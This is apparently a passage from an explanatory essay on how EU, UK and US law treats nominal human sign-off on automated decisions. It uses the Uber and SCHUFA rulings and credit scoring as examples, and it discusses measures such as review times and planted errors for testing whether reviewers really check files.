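Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, would apply to an EU bank that told a customer its software had made a decision. If an officer signed the decision letter, the bank could argue that the article did not apply, but regulators and courts have tried to block that argument when the officer did nothing except sign.

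### The word "solely"

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. As Kaczmarczyk (2026) explains in *Iluzja kontroli*, an organization may still automate such a decision if a law allows it, a contract makes it necessary or the person explicitly consents. The organization must then let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the result.

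Human review can therefore matter at two stages. If a person takes a real part in the decision, Article 22 does not apply to it. If nobody does, the person affected can demand human intervention afterwards. Maya's signing officer would act at the first stage and her appeal officer at the second.

This gives the bank a reason to add a signer. If the article doesn't apply, the bank needs no exception and owes Maya none of these safeguards. It may not have to explain its software either. In *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (2023), Metikoš criticizes the Amsterdam Court of Appeal for holding that people are entitled to information about the logic of a decision only if it was fully automated. The Austrian data protection authority had interpreted this right more broadly in 2020. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, added a right to an explanation of decisions that rely on certain high-risk systems,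 even if a person makes the final decision.

European regulators addressed reviewers who merely sign off on automated decisions in guidelines last revised in February 2018. According to Metikoš, the guidelines require human involvement to be more than symbolic and to come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. The law firm BDK Advokati notes in its commentary *Uber judgment* that the reviewer must also consider all the relevant data. A credit officer who is allowed to depart from the score and knows how to read a credit file would still fail this last requirement if they signed without opening the file.

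The test does not require reviewers to disagree with the software. An officer who studies 100 files and agrees every time could pass. A low override rate may simply mean that the software is accurate, so it is not enough to determine whether the human involvement is real.

### Drivers dismissed by Uber

Dutch courts reached opposite conclusions about whether the same Uber employees provided real human involvement. Four drivers who had lost their accounts for alleged fraud argued that software had made the decision. Uber replied that its Operational Risk team decided after receiving a fraud signal from the algorithm (EU Law Analysis, 2021). Two employees had to agree before Uber deactivated an account, and the lower court accepted this as human intervention (WageIndicator, *March 2021*).

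On appeal, Uber added that its protocols required the employees to analyse facts beyond the software's output. It also claimed that the Krakow team had investigated every case manually. In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber had not shown that this work was much more than a "purely symbolic act", in the words of WageIndicator's *April 2023*.

The court wanted to know how the employees had influenced the outcome, but Uber did not explain. There was no evidence that anyone had contacted three of the drivers or heard their side. The court also had no examples or figures for cases in which the team had spoken to a suspended driver before deciding whether to make the suspension permanent. It ruled that Uber had infringed Article 22 in the three drivers' cases. Eurofound, an EU agency that studies working conditions, describes the judgment as a rejection of Uber's "human in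 the loop" defence.

The fourth driver lost on this point because Uber had interviewed him before deactivating his account, and the court thought this made real human intervention sufficiently plausible. An interview is useful evidence because it gives the driver a chance to correct a mistake. But an employee could interview a driver after already deciding to follow the software, and another could examine a driver's trips carefully without speaking to him. The judgment is better evidence of what a company must prove than of what the employees in Krakow actually did.

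Having no human reviewer can lead to a large fine. In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000, as its French counterpart reported in *Automated decisions* (CNIL, 2026). The Dutch authority found that Uber had deactivated drivers without any human intervention, temporarily for suspected fraud and temporarily or permanently for low ratings. Uber plans to appeal and denies ever automating permanent deactivations, according to a Reuters report carried by Euronext. Other companies could respond to the fine by giving reviewers time to investigate, or by hiring people to approve decisions without investigating them.

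### When a score is already the decision

The bank could also buy its scores from another company, so that the bank's officer, not the scorer, always makes the final decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave lenders estimates of how likely a person was to repay. After a bank refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA for information about her data. It told her the score but refused to disclose how it had weighted the data, and said that the lenders made the decisions.

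In *SCHUFA Holding*, decided in December 2023, the Court of Justice of the EU held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score almost always led to refusal. The judges also wanted to prevent a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the credit agency SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank could not, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

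Under the ruling, when a bank nearly always follows the scores it buys from an agency, the agency's calculation may already fall under Article 22, even if an officer with full authority to depart from the score signs each decision. The ruling is less clearly useful when a bank scores applicants with its own software, because the bank is then responsible for both the score and the officer's approval. In that case, it matters more whether the officer takes a real part in the decision.

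It may also be hard to decide how much reliance counts as strong. A bank that refuses 98 of 100 applicants with poor scores might have studied every file or none.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, suggests a more cautious approach in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). It argues that when people rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organization should presume the system operates autonomously and supervise it accordingly. The EDPS offers the paper as practical advice and disclaims any legal interpretation, so the paper does not extend the ruling.

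### Revisions in Brussels and London

The European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR on 19 November 2025, according to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*. The proposed Article 22 would let a bank treat full automation as necessary for a contract even if an officer could make the decision. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal would move away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. A later draft from the Council, which represents the member states' governments, appeared to drop the change, as EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) notes.

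Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) reported in June that this proposal and its companion on AI had "diverged sharply". Negotiators had provisionally agreed on the AI changes on 7 May. The proposed rewrite of Article 22 has not replaced the existing test.

The UK has gone further with the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, under which a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision results from profiling, the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone. The Act leaves "meaningful" largely undefined, although ministers may make regulations about what counts.

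It also allows organizations to automate most significant decisions, with stricter limits when they use sensitive data such as health records. Organizations must inform the people affected, let them make representations, and give them a way to obtain human intervention and contest the decision. A British bank can therefore usually admit that software made a decision, so it has less need to pretend that an officer did. It still has some incentive to do so, since these safeguards do not apply to decisions with meaningful human involvement.

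### What overseers must be able to do

Article 14 of the AI Act applies to high-risk systems whether or not a person makes the final decision, so adding someone to sign off on decisions does not exempt a system. High-risk systems include most software that assesses people's creditworthiness. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.

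Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, watch for malfunctions and interpret its output. They must also be able to disregard or reverse that output and stop the system. The article specifically requires them to remain aware of automation bias. A separate provision requires the organization using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

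The most concrete duty applies to systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and immigration. Kaczmarczyk objects that, for other systems, the Act gives no detailed criteria for when oversight is effective. A trained officer with a working override button might have every ability on the list and still have only 72 seconds for each file. Regulators and courts will have to decide whether that officer can oversee the system "effectively".

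It will take time for cases to test the EU AI Act's high-risk duties. Amendments to the Act entered into force on 27 July 2026, as the National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

### State rules in the United States

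The United States has no general federal counterpart to Article 22, but some states require a person to take part in particular decisions. Their rules differ in how specifically they describe what that person must do.

| Rule | Decisions covered | What the person must do |
|---|---|---|
| California privacy regulations (2025) | Significant decisions about matters such as jobs, housing and credit | Know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision |
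| California health insurance law (2024) | Whether a treatment is medically necessary | As a licensed clinician, consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances |
| Arizona health insurance law (2025) | Denials on grounds of medical necessity | As a medical director, review each denial individually and exercise independent medical judgment |
| California employment law (September 2026) | Firing | Take part in the decision, which AI may not make alone |

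The privacy regulations contain a binding definition of human involvement that is very close to the European regulators' test. They also create the same incentive as in Europe, because a business whose reviewers meet the definition avoids the rules on automated decisions. Businesses already using automated decision technology have until January 2027 to comply.

The health insurance laws leave less room for a nominal reviewer because they specify what the clinician must consider or how they must consider it. A doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a denial and never opens the patient's file, as Cigna's doctors reportedly did, could hardly meet either requirement. How much a ban on firing by AI alone protects an employee depends on the manager's part in the decision. A manager might catch a false accusation by looking into the alleged misconduct, but not by only forwarding the software's recommendation.

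### Time, planted errors and reasons

None of these rules sets a minimum time per file or a share of errors that reviewers must catch. Kasneci and Kasneci propose measuring both in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (2026), where they call nominal review "fictional human oversight". The article is a perspective piece and does not test the measures.

Review time is the easiest evidence of human involvement to record. Kasneci and Kasneci recommend a minimum review time for safety-critical decisions, and the EDPS adds that the time needed depends on the task. Checking that a photograph shows someone driving takes less time than judging whether the driver broke the law. If an officer at Maya's bank needed ten minutes per file, 400 files would take almost 67 hours, so the bank would need more than eight officers to review them in one working day. One officer assigned all 400 that day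 couldn't spend ten minutes on each. However, a long recorded time is weak evidence of real review, because an officer can leave a file open while doing something else.

Planted errors test whether a reviewer notices mistakes. The European Data Protection Supervisor describes how airport security systems insert fictional threats into X-ray images at unpredictable intervals, with immediate feedback on whether screeners spotted them. This measures performance and keeps screeners alert when real threats are rare. A bank could give its reviewers test files in which the software had misread an applicant's income and recommended refusal.

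Suppose the bank plants 50 such files over a month and an officer catches ten. The detection rate is 20%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 11% to 33%, so even this small test would show that the officer misses most of the errors. The bank would also have to count how often the officer rejects correct recommendations, since those new errors could outnumber the corrections.

Test files with planted mistakes work best when the mistake has a known answer, such as a misread income. A misjudged risk of default can't be planted in the same way, because a risky applicant may repay and a safe one may not. A high detection rate for misread figures would therefore be poor evidence that officers recognize bad predictions. Officers may also work more carefully if they know some files are tests. This is good for applicants, but officers may catch fewer mistakes if the tests stop.

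Someone has to examine individual cases to judge the quality of overrides. The EDPS recommends regular external audits that cover how far staff depend on the system. It cites an audit that found police followed the recommendations of VioGén, a Spanish tool for assessing the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases. That figure is a reason to examine the cases. The EDPS also describes a "four-eyes" arrangement in which two people assess a case without knowing each other's decision. Auditors could recheck a sample of cases in the same way.

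Written reasons can help auditors too, if reviewers have to give them whether they accept or reject an output. The EDPS mentions asking for an explanation when a reviewer rejects an output. Requiring one only then would make agreement the easier choice, as Privacy International complains about the Home Office's immigration tool. Kasneci and Kasneci instead recommend a field in which reviewers justify the decision in their own words. Auditors would learn little from a stock phrase such as "income too low", but a reason that mentions something the recommendation left out, such as Maya's operation, would be good evidence that the officer had read the file.

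Reviewers can also fail because of what their managers reward. The EDPS gives the example of Robodebt, an Australian scheme that compared welfare recipients' reported incomes with tax records and sent out debt notices. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but many processed them without proper review because their targets rewarded volume. Auditors who tested only the reviewers could blame employees for failures caused by their targets.

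### Publishing the results

The EDPS endorses Laux's (2023) proposal that institutions disclose whether human oversight is genuine or symbolic and publish test results showing how well it works. If Maya could see that her bank's officers catch only 20% of planted errors, she might stop taking a signature as proof that someone had checked her application. Public judgment could then depend more on what reviewers do.

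No experiment appears to have shown participants a reviewer's detection rate. Experiments that described reviewers' work in words have had conflicting results on how much the depth of the review matters.

Publishing detection rates could put an honest bank at a disadvantage. Suppose one bank reports that its officers catch 60% of planted errors, while another says only that "a trained officer reviews every decision". The second bank's officers might catch none, but its statement may sound better because it doesn't mention missed errors. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning people to read the slogan, a detection rate of 10% or a detection rate of 90%. If people rated the slogan as highly as the 90% rate, voluntary publication would do little to discourage nominal review, and regulators would have a reason to require every bank to report the same kinds of figures.

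Such figures could also protect people who never read them, because lawyers and regulators could use records of review times and of how many planted errors reviewers caught to challenge a company's claim that its employees had really investigated. The Amsterdam court had to judge Uber's reviewers without examples or numbers showing what they had done.
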